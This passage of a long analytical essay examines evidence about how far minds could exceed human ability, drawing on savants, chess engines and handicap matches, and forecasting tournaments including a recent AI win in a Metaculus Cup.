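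- 1/7 = 0.142857142857…
- 2/7 = 0.285714285714…
- 3/7 = 0.428571428571…

The same six digits repeat in the same order, and only the starting point changes. Fractions with 97 as the denominator work the same way, but with 96 digits. Someone who memorizes those digits can give the decimals of any fraction from 1/97 to 96/97 by starting at the right place. Someone who hasn't memorized them can use long division and carry forward only a remainder smaller than 97 at each step.

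*Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* (Rieznik, Lebedev and Sigman, 2017) reports that the mathematics writer Ronald Doerfler timed Tammet's recitation. Tammet slowed down between blocks of digits, as expected if he had memorized them in blocks. SF's pauses between groups of digits followed a similar pattern. The timing makes memorization more likely than calculation with shapes, but it isn't proof, because people also tend to group digits when they read them aloud.

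Claims like these can gain authority as academics repeat them. In *Iconic Mathematics*, Kramer (2022) cites earlier publications for the claims that Peek memorized 9,000 books and that Tammet can learn a language in a week, but tests neither.

### Whether performers have misled scientists

Rieznik and his colleagues argue that researchers often mistake a well-chosen method for an extraordinary brain. In one example, a calculating prodigy gave the third and fourth digits of large powers. He might have worked out the whole number, but he could also have memorized a table of 990 two-digit entries, covering 90 bases and 11 exponents. For the sines of whole-degree angles to ten digits, a table of 91 numbers would be enough, because the values for angles above 90 degrees differ at most in sign.

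According to the paper, magicians would spot such shortcuts more easily than neuroscientists. Performers also have a motive to hide them, since a calculation looks more impressive when the audience can't tell how it was done. The paper recommends that researchers ask prodigies to explain their methods and then compare response times across different problems.

Rieznik and his colleagues are also sceptical of claims about the artist Stephen Wiltshire. Treffert described a drawing that Wiltshire made after a 45-minute helicopter ride over Rome as "impeccably accurate", but they know of no study that has measured its accuracy. Researchers could still measure it by comparing the drawing with photographs.

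The paper is right that a demonstration alone is weak evidence of how someone did it. But it is an opinion article with no new experiments, and showing that a table could produce an answer doesn't show that a particular person used one. Learning thousands of digits is also a feat of memory, even if the method is well known. The claim that virtually anyone can reach this level "with some practice" is too strong, since SF trained for hundreds of hours and another volunteer gave up far short of his level. Professional performers also have more reason to hide a method than the twins did, who had lived in institutions since childhood.

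### Snyder's theory of hidden abilities

The physicist Allan Snyder thinks that everyone has savant abilities but most people can't use them. He bases this on how much processing the brain does without awareness. To judge the distance of a cup, for example, it compares slightly different images from the two eyes. He thinks most people become aware only of the result ("a cup, within reach"), while savants lack some conceptual processing and can use the raw information. According to Discover's *The Inner Savant*, he thinks an ordinary reader could probably multiply 147,631,789 by 23,674 instantly.

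His main examples are people who gained a skill after an injury or illness. Orlando Serrell was hit on the head by a baseball at age 10, and some months later began recalling large numbers of licence plates, song lyrics and weather reports. The neurologist Bruce Miller has seen patients with frontotemporal dementia develop an interest and skill in art as they lose language. Most of these patients had unusually low activity in the left temporal lobe.

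These cases show that damage can change what a person notices and enjoys, and perhaps make some kinds of drawing easier, but they don't show that a complete skill existed before the damage. Serrell's memory, for instance, could have improved partly because he started paying attention to different things. Judging distance is also very different from multiplying nine-digit numbers. The circuits that compare images from the two eyes are specialized for that job, and nobody has found a way to use them for arithmetic.

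Snyder also proposes that savant skills come from a processor that divides things into equal parts. This would explain why the twins saw 111 as three 37s and why they noticed primes, which can't be divided this way, but it also means the theory depends partly on Sacks's story.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation offers a more direct test, because it can briefly disrupt activity in part of the brain. Robyn Young and Michael Ridding used it on 17 volunteers who drew horses, calculated weekdays and multiplied numbers. Five improved, though not to savant levels, and separate measurements suggested that the stimulation had reached the intended area only in those five. With so few volunteers and several tasks, some improvement could have happened by chance.

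In 2006, Snyder and three colleagues, inspired by the twins' matches, tested how well twelve people could guess the number of dots in large groups shown for a moment. After stimulation of the left anterior temporal lobe, ten of the twelve guessed more accurately, and eight of those ten got worse again as the effect wore off, which practice alone would not explain. The participants also had a session of sham stimulation, and the researchers calculated that there was less than a one in a thousand chance that so many people would do best just after the real stimulation.

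The result is interesting, but it comes from twelve people and concerns better guesses, not exact counting. It seems that no one has independently replicated it in the twenty years since. If the effect is real, disrupting one brain area may make people slightly better at estimating quantities, which is very different from seeing at a glance that there are 111 matches.

### The argument from savants

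Writers who cite savants as evidence of headroom usually have something like this in mind:

1. Savants can do things that other people can't.
2. Their brains are of ordinary size, and many have an impairment.
3. So ordinary brain tissue can support these abilities, and what limits other people is how their brains are organized or used.

If this is right, a mind could be much more capable than a typical human one without more or faster neurons. The argument depends on what "can't" means. If it means that most people can't do these things now, the conclusion holds, but SF's training is better evidence for it than savants are. The stronger claim, that other people couldn't do them even after years of practice, would require a well-tested example, and neither the twins' primes nor Peek's books provide one.

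Practice could explain a lot. Horwitz and colleagues wrote in 1969 that the twins had devoted their time to "practically nothing else" but the calendar since they were nine. Practice is a weaker explanation for Nadia, an autistic girl who, according to Discover, drew galloping horses from memory at three and a half with the skill of a trained adult. She can't have had years of training, so something about how she saw or remembered horses was probably unusual from the start. But trained adults can draw such horses too, so her case shows how early a skill can appear but doesn't show that it can exceed human limits.

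Savant skills are also narrow. George handled dates thousands of years away but could not work out how many times 400 goes into 3150. Savants don't seem to have unusually large working memories either. *Idiot savant flawed genius or clever Hans* cites a 1973 study in which savants' digit spans ranged from 5 to 9, which was better than other people with the same IQ but normal for adults in general. These savants therefore don't support the argument that a larger working memory would make a mind more intelligent.

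Many savants also have serious difficulties with other tasks. Peek couldn't button his clothes and depended on his father. When someone told him as a child to lower his voice, he slid down in his chair. Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant* suggests that when the left hemisphere can't work properly, the right may compensate by developing new skills. If so, savants may gain one ability by losing others, and the amount of brain tissue might still limit how many abilities a person can have at once. But these difficulties may also come partly from spending so much time on one subject.

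Another reply is that computers already do what savants are famous for. A laptop can test a twenty-digit number for primality in a fraction of a second and store Peek's whole library, so we don't need savants to prove that such abilities are possible. These abilities also tell us little about general intelligence, because a computer can find primes and store novels without being able to do good science.

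### Why one person can't have a whole new faculty

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that any savant has mental machinery that other people lack. In his 2008 essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, he argues that a complex adaptation needs many genes that work together, and that sexual reproduction keeps shuffling them. Suppose that a new faculty needs ten genes, each of which one person in ten carries. If people inherit them independently, only one person in

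10¹⁰ = 10 billion

has the full set. Evolution therefore has to build such a faculty gradually. One useful gene spreads to almost everyone before another that depends on it gains much advantage. By the time the faculty is complete, nearly the whole species has it.

Readers of the essay have debated whether savants refute this. If the twins could really see that a twenty-digit number was prime, they would seem to have had a complex faculty that hardly anyone else has. One answer is that the stories are unreliable or that the savants practised far more than people realize. Snyder's answer is that everyone has the faculty and savants merely have access to it. That would fit Yudkowsky's argument, but it doesn't explain why evolution would have given everyone the ability to recognize large primes, which would have been useless to our ancestors.

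A fair objection is that people are bad at judging which abilities need new mental mechanisms. Before anyone had trained SF, repeating 79 digits after hearing them once might have seemed to need a different kind of brain. A small inherited difference, such as a stronger interest in calendars, can have large effects because the child then builds a skill with the same learning mechanisms everyone has.

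Yudkowsky's argument therefore allows for very large differences between people, as long as those differences don't need a complex new design. It also doesn't apply to machines, because an engineer can add ten parts that work only together without waiting for each one to spread through a population. So the absence of a confirmed superhuman savant is weak evidence about what an artificial mind could do.

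## How far chess machines have passed the best players

Chess shows much more clearly than savants how far ability can exceed the human level. People have studied the game for centuries, and the best players train full-time. These players and chess programs, called *engines*, have numerical ratings.

### What a 700-point gap means

Most chess ratings follow a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and a player's *expected score* is the average number of points per game. For a player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's, it is

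1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal players therefore expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. With a lead of 700 points, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, so the expected score is

1 / 1.018 ≈ 0.98

The weaker player would score fewer than two points in a hundred games, about the same as three or four draws and no wins.

Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014 and again in 2019, the highest rating any person has had on the list of FIDE, the international chess federation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for the engine Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero as of 19 April 2026. If these ratings are taken at face value, Stockfish is 770 points above Carlsen's peak, and he would score about one point in a hundred games against it.

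### Separate pools

The two ratings are probably not on the same scale. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between engines and people can connect the scales, and the strongest engines no longer play rated games against people. The chess site Lichess also says that ratings can be used to compare players only within the same pool.

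Ratings differ even between engine lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Both lists are for games that start with the pieces shuffled, but the opponents and the shuffles differ. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, notes that two other lists agree for engines near 3500 but differ by 200 to 250 points for engines about as strong as good amateurs. According to a reply to De Billoëz's forum post *Real engine ELO* (2026), in 2000 the testers behind an early list lowered all its ratings by 100 points because the top ones looked too high compared with people's.

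Even if the real gap is 200 rating points smaller than it appears, Carlsen at his best would still score fewer than four points in a hundred games against an engine. Engines are clearly much stronger than people, but the exact size of the gap is unknown.

### Giving masters an extra rook

Handicap matches avoid this problem because the engine plays people directly but starts with fewer pieces. An extra rook is normally more than enough for a master to win.

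Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in November 2025 between Leela, playing without one of its rooks, and club players and masters. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela played up to twelve games at once at the speed of *blitz*, in which each side has only a few minutes. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for 22 points to 9. Reversing Elo's formula turns this into a rating difference:

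400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155 points

Leela's opponents had an average rating of 2166, so Leela did as well as a player rated 2321 would have done with a full set of pieces.

Leela does even better when people also have to play fast. The blitz results below come from the same page, from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Hikaru Nakamura is one of the world's best blitz players.

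| Leela plays without | Opponent | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Its queen, for an opposing knight | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to finish the queen-for-knight challenge with a winning score. Grandmasters and other strong players played more than 400 games in the challenge at the same time limit as his.

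A perfect player would always win with an extra rook, so these scores measure how often people make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%. Leela's results with the rook handicap were nearly 600 rating points better in blitz than in the slow games. Since Leela moved quickly in both, most of that difference probably comes from people having less time to think.

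The Jerusalem page estimates that, in slow games, Leela would be evenly matched with a person rated about 2400 who has an extra rook, or one rated about 2600 who has an extra knight. The knight estimate is less certain because only two of the Jerusalem games tested that handicap. These versions of Leela use networks trained for handicap games and are good at keeping positions complicated, which works better against people than it would against another engine.

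### What a master sees in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, or even fewer, but that they consider better moves.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon looked for the source of chess skill in what players perceive. They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and skill made no difference.

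So the master remembered more because he saw familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw separate ones, not because he had a better memory in general. SF had similarly heard running times in a list of digits, and like SF, the master paused between groups when he set up the pieces. Five chunks of four or five pieces would be enough to remember most of the board. He hadn't just memorized famous games, because in a further test he did about equally well on the positions he recognized (83%) and those he did not recognize (79%).

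The experiment included only one master, but its results agree with de Groot's earlier ones. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* has since revised one detail, reporting that experts have a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

Chess masters use knowledge built up over years to work around the limit on working memory, but they are still limited in how many positions they can examine before a move, typically fewer than a hundred.

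### Billions of positions for each move

An engine like Stockfish tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on to some depth. It gives every final position a score and then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side leads to

35⁶ ≈ 1.8 billion positions

*Alpha-beta pruning* avoids most of this work. Once the engine finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it happens to try the best moves first, it has to examine only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion final positions, and it can use the time it saves to look further ahead.

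In the discussion of De Billoëz's post, the engine tester John Kominek estimates that engines on the best hardware examine about 137 billion (2³⁷) positions per move in a slow game. That is over a billion times as many as a person examines. An engine also keeps the results it needs later, while a person calculating a long line often loses track of where the pieces would be.

Chess engines most obviously exceed human limits on speed and reliable memory. They are weaker evidence about limits on relational complexity, because the search makes a huge number of small comparisons and never has to process them all together.

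A chess program's strength depends only partly on how many positions it examines. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero still won their 1,000-game match, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. It could examine far fewer positions because its neural network was better at identifying promising ones.

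### Grandmaster play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind tested how well a program could play chess by judgment alone, without searching through possible replies. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in 530 million positions, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. They then trained a neural network to predict those evaluations. The program plays whichever legal move the network rates highest.

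The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE's. In the queen-for-knight games, a performance of 2860 on Lichess corresponded to about 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale. By that comparison, the network would be slightly above 2600 on FIDE's scale, which is grandmaster level but well below the world's best. People also have little time to calculate in blitz, so the result doesn't show that the network would do as well in slow games.

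The network's judgment still depended on calculation, since Stockfish had done the searching in advance. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls the result a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish's search but says a perfect one is still out of reach. A network can also learn to look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and his colleagues found signs that one of Leela's networks represents moves it will play later in the game.

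Other networks soon did as well or better. A similar network in *Stop Regressing* (2024), trained with an improved method, matched a version of AlphaZero that used 400 steps of search, at least on chess puzzles. A network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) recognized a *fortress*, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. Such positions are hard for search because an engine may have to look dozens of moves ahead to find that nothing works. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes Leela's BT4 network as playing at grandmaster level without search.

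These networks suggest that machines owe part of their lead to better judgment, which a person would not gain just by thinking faster. But search is still valuable, since all the best engines use it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

If better judgment is partly knowledge, people might be able to learn it. Much of AlphaZero's knowledge is already familiar to them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without any human games.

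Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They compared the network's internal activity along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with its activity along worse lines. For each concept, they looked for a list of numbers **v**, as many of them zero as possible, that satisfied

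**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and **z**⁻ the activity along a worse one. A concept is therefore something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives don't. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

Most of the candidates were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them in two stages:

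1. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

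In one example, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing the bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

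The four participants were all current or former world champions. They first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
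| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on only 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2, so the standard error should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The improvement is probably still more than chance, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

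Even if the players really improved, they might not have learned the concepts. Seeing a few of AlphaZero's solutions might have led them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have tested it. The study also counted answers as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choice, and it didn't measure whether anyone went on to win more games.

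The study is therefore promising but weak evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge. It gives little indication of how much they could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network. The champions also missed about half of the puzzles after studying the solutions. A person can learn that a quiet bishop move is sometimes worth considering without being able to check the many lines that show whether it works in a given position.

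### The ceiling of perfect play

The rules of chess end any game that goes on too long without progress, so the number of possible games is finite. In principle, someone could start from the final positions and work backwards, labelling every earlier position as a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. Computers have done this for all positions with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings. The whole game has far too many positions for this, but most experts expect the starting position to be a draw.

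The best engines already draw most of their games against one another. AlphaZero drew 839 games with Stockfish, and Ed Schröder reports in *Diary STC rating list* that a January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 62% of 27,000 games against other strong engines. Testers often start such games from openings that favour one side, because too many games from the normal starting position end in draws.

Draws also limit how high a rating can go. Suppose the best engine could draw nine games out of ten against a perfect player. The perfect player would score 0.55 per game, which corresponds to a lead of

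400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45) ≈ 35 points

In Kominek's experiments, the ratings of recent versions of Stockfish levelled off at around 3600 as he let them examine more positions, as one would expect if they were approaching perfect play. But those versions mostly played against themselves, and two engines with the same weakness can draw a game that a perfect player would have won. The gap between the best human players and perfect play is therefore large but finite, and engines may already have covered most of it.

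Chess gives engines advantages that most human work doesn't offer. Both players can see the whole position and the rules never change, so an engine can work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. If it had even one rule wrong, such as how a knight moves, it would examine billions of positions that could never occur. A doctor choosing a treatment has no exact rules for how the patient's body will respond, so looking further ahead soon stops helping.

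A machine can also practise chess very quickly, and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaZero learned from about 44 million games against itself, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day. A company setting the price of a new product can't practise like that. It may wait a year to find out how well the product sold, and it can't replay that year with a different price.

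## Forecasting with more causes than a person can track

A company that sets a price has to predict how customers and competitors will react, and it can't calculate their responses the way a chess engine calculates moves. Many important decisions depend on such forecasts. If people forecast poorly because they can consider only a few causes at once, a mind with a larger working memory might do much better. Kaj Sotala argued this in a 2017 paper in *Physica Scripta*, which is the fullest attempt to work out from human limits how far intelligence could exceed the human level.

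### From expertise to larger models

Sotala starts from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To achieve a goal, an agent has to predict which actions will bring it about, and a more intelligent agent learns to do this from fewer observations. How far a machine could exceed people then depends on how much better it could predict the results of its actions from the same evidence.

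Human experts make such predictions with *mental representations*, learned patterns that let them see what matters in a situation and what should happen next. One of Gary Klein's examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. He noticed something was wrong before he could explain why, and at first he credited extrasensory perception for his decision.

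In an unfamiliar situation, an expert has to imagine how events will unfold. Klein reported in 1999 that these mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six *transitions*, or steps from one state to the next. He tentatively attributed the limit to working memory, and it is close to Halford's limit of four variables. In one case, a professor used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor was right in many respects, but he expected the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised, and it was more cautious. Less expert people named only two of the variables and relied mostly on their political views.

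Sotala infers that a system with more working memory could build larger models. Computer simulations already contain thousands of variables, and an explicit model is easy to correct after a mistake, for example by adding the government's caution as a fourth variable. A person who researches a detail can lose track of the whole question, but a machine with several streams of attention could follow the whole in one stream while others researched parts of it and shared what they found. Sotala adds that more memory chips would not be enough, because working memory may depend on how well a mind separates relevant information from irrelevant information.

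Klein's limit applies to what people simulate in their heads. An economist can put thirty variables in a spreadsheet, and meteorologists have used computers for decades. A machine should therefore be compared with people who have paper, computers and colleagues, which makes forecasting tournaments a better test than Klein's interviews.

### Checking the tournament scores

Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, starting in September 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update them until each question closed.

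The project graded forecasts with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

A Brier score of zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.5. A 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores 1.62. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a score of 0.32 for someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, and about 0.13 for someone who is always 93% confident and right 93% of the time.

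After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in elite teams and called them *superforecasters*. Sotala reports that they scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for other participants, and had improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. That would be an extraordinary gain in one year. But the figures that Mellers and colleagues give for the second year show where the 0.07 comes from:

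| Second-year forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Regular teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The 0.07 is for forecasts made in the last week before a question closed, when the answer was often nearly settled. For forecasts made in the first week, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the second year too. But they were still more accurate than everyone else, which is what Sotala's argument depends on. Their first-week forecasts were about as accurate as trained individuals' last-week forecasts.

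Sotala's figures for teamwork have a similar problem, because he takes the first year's from last-week forecasts and the second year's from first-week forecasts. In last-week forecasts, the advantage of teams over individuals was 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year and 0.08 to 0.10 in the second. Sotala gives 0.02 to 0.08 for the second year, which makes the advantage appear to shrink. The corrected comparison slightly strengthens his argument, since he regards a team as a crude version of several streams of attention. But team members also encouraged one another and criticized one another's reasoning, so some of the advantage may not come from working in parallel.

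He also cites a claim that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. As he acknowledges, the claim comes from a newspaper columnist quoting an unnamed participant, and the intelligence agencies have never confirmed it.

His most important evidence is that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Other accounts give different numbers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* compares 300 days with 60, citing a later study by Mellers. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, compares 400 days with 150 in *How much better can we get*. By these accounts, the best forecasters could see about 2.7 to 5 times as far ahead as the rest.

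### More causes or better ones

If superforecasters had gained their lead by considering ten times as many causes, that would strongly support the value of a larger working memory. Sotala doubts they did, because some spent only a few hours a day on forecasting and had many questions to answer. If Sotala is right, something else must account for much of their lead.

Effort may partly explain why superforecasters were more accurate. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for regular teams and 1.4 for people working alone. Their methods may also have helped, since Mellers and colleagues found that about 45 minutes of training in probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events, improved accuracy for the rest of the year. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of the same tournament, also links accuracy to political knowledge,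 open-mindedness and cognitive ability. People with more cognitive ability tend to have more working memory, so working memory may have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors.

One superforecaster, Bill Flack, had to predict whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first checked whether polonium could still be detectable after several years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian enemy and contamination of the body after death, and researched what each would have required. Splitting the question this way, which also makes Halford's problems easier, meant that Flack needed to consider only a few things at a time and could write the rest down.

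An invented example shows how little memory such a method can take. Suppose a bridge will open by June only if the steel arrives on time (80% likely), the work then passes inspection (90%) and the spring after that is dry (70%). The chance is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

A person can make a forecast by considering one cause at a time and keeping only a running total, but this method fails when the effect of one cause depends on the others. For example, whether protests bring down a government may depend on whether the army is loyal, and the army's loyalty may matter more when food is short. If ten yes-or-no causes can all affect one another's influence, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each may need its own probability.

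A machine could easily store 1,024 probabilities, but it would still have to estimate them. The United States has held 60 presidential elections since 1788, so even if each had involved a different combination of causes, they would cover less than 6% of the possible combinations. A model with too many variables can fit past elections perfectly and predict the next one badly, because it has learned coincidences. With so few cases, leaving causes out often improves a forecast. More working memory would help most where records are plentiful, or where knowledge from other subjects can make up for missing records.

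Sotala is more optimistic about the same evidence. He argues that if a single extra variable made the difference in the Polish case, even a modest increase in the size of a model could greatly improve its predictions. That is possible, but the professor also knew better than the others how his variables affected one another, so he might have made better predictions even with far fewer variables than they had.

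He also notes that superforecasters distinguished between probabilities as close as 3% and 4%, and that rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5% made them less accurate. Considering more possibilities might allow even finer distinctions. But these are worth very little. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the error adds 2(*p* − *q*)² to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points, which costs

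2 × 0.025² ≈ 0.001

The superforecasters' lead over trained teams in the first week was 0.15, more than a hundred times as large.

### The price of seeing further ahead

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence argue that no amount of intelligence can remove certain limits on prediction. The standard example is the weather, which is *chaotic*, meaning that small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

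Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Making the starting measurements 1,000 times more precise then delays the failure by

2 days × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 20 days

Forecasting another 20 days ahead would require measurements 1,000 times more precise again, or a million times more precise than the original ones. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller still, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones. A better mind could make fewer calculation mistakes, but it couldn't recover information that the instruments never recorded.

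Nobody has equations for politics, so nobody can calculate how fast errors grow there, but the tournaments suggest some limit. According to Tetlock, accuracy on geopolitical questions falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman give a more extreme example, asking how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. History would surely have been different, but there seems to be no way to know how.

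Chance also matters over shorter periods. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The project counted this as a yes, and trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. The teams had probably reasoned better, and this made their score worse. Even a forecaster who knew that the true chance was exactly 20% would have scored 1.28 once the event happened.

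Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that their existence doesn't show that people are close to them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until better theories and instruments made it reliable. A subject that looks unpredictable to one forecaster may therefore be fairly predictable to another. The consequences of a surprising event may also be predictable. Superforecasters have shown no ability to predict attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but they could have given useful answers afterwards about whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

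He also uses the tournament results against the claim that forecasting further ahead takes exponentially more effort. The superforecasters saw about three times as far as others without considering vastly more causes. This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit, but much weaker evidence about the superforecasters, who may have gained their range with little extra effort by using information that others had ignored. Once a forecaster has used all the available information, extending the range further could become as hard as it is for the weather. Mellers and colleagues write that nobody knows how close their research is to the best possible forecasts.

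Acting well also takes less foresight than predicting well. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, by responding to temperature changes as they happen. A mind that could not predict next year's harvest might still prevent a famine by storing grain. The limits on prediction therefore do not exactly determine what a more intelligent mind could achieve, although it would still need to know which preparations were worth making.

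### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) raises a different doubt, that discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones are used up. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. Drug companies obtained more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at the same pace between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more people and money into the research, while its productivity fell by a factor of 18.

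Thorstad argues that this comes from the problems themselves rather than the people working on them, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it. Forecasting may follow the same pattern. A forecaster can learn in less than an hour to check how often similar events have happened, which helps on many questions. Reading every country's election reports takes far longer and might help on one question in a hundred.

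He argues against the claim that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder modest steps beyond current knowledge. So even if he is completely right, a machine could become much better than the best human forecaster. The chip industry also shows that large progress is possible despite falling productivity, if someone keeps paying for it.

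Sotala offers some evidence that the returns don't diminish too steeply. He cites Yudkowsky's point that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If each step in ability had required exponentially more brain, a brain four times larger would have added little ability. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody knows how many steps separate a chimpanzee from a person, and much of what people can do comes from knowledge that earlier generations collected.

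### The first AI to win a Metaculus Cup

Sotala could draw only on human forecasting tournaments, but systems built on language models now compete with people on the same questions. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead. It projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its selected professional forecasters by mid-2027.

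On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions listed in *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, include the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship.

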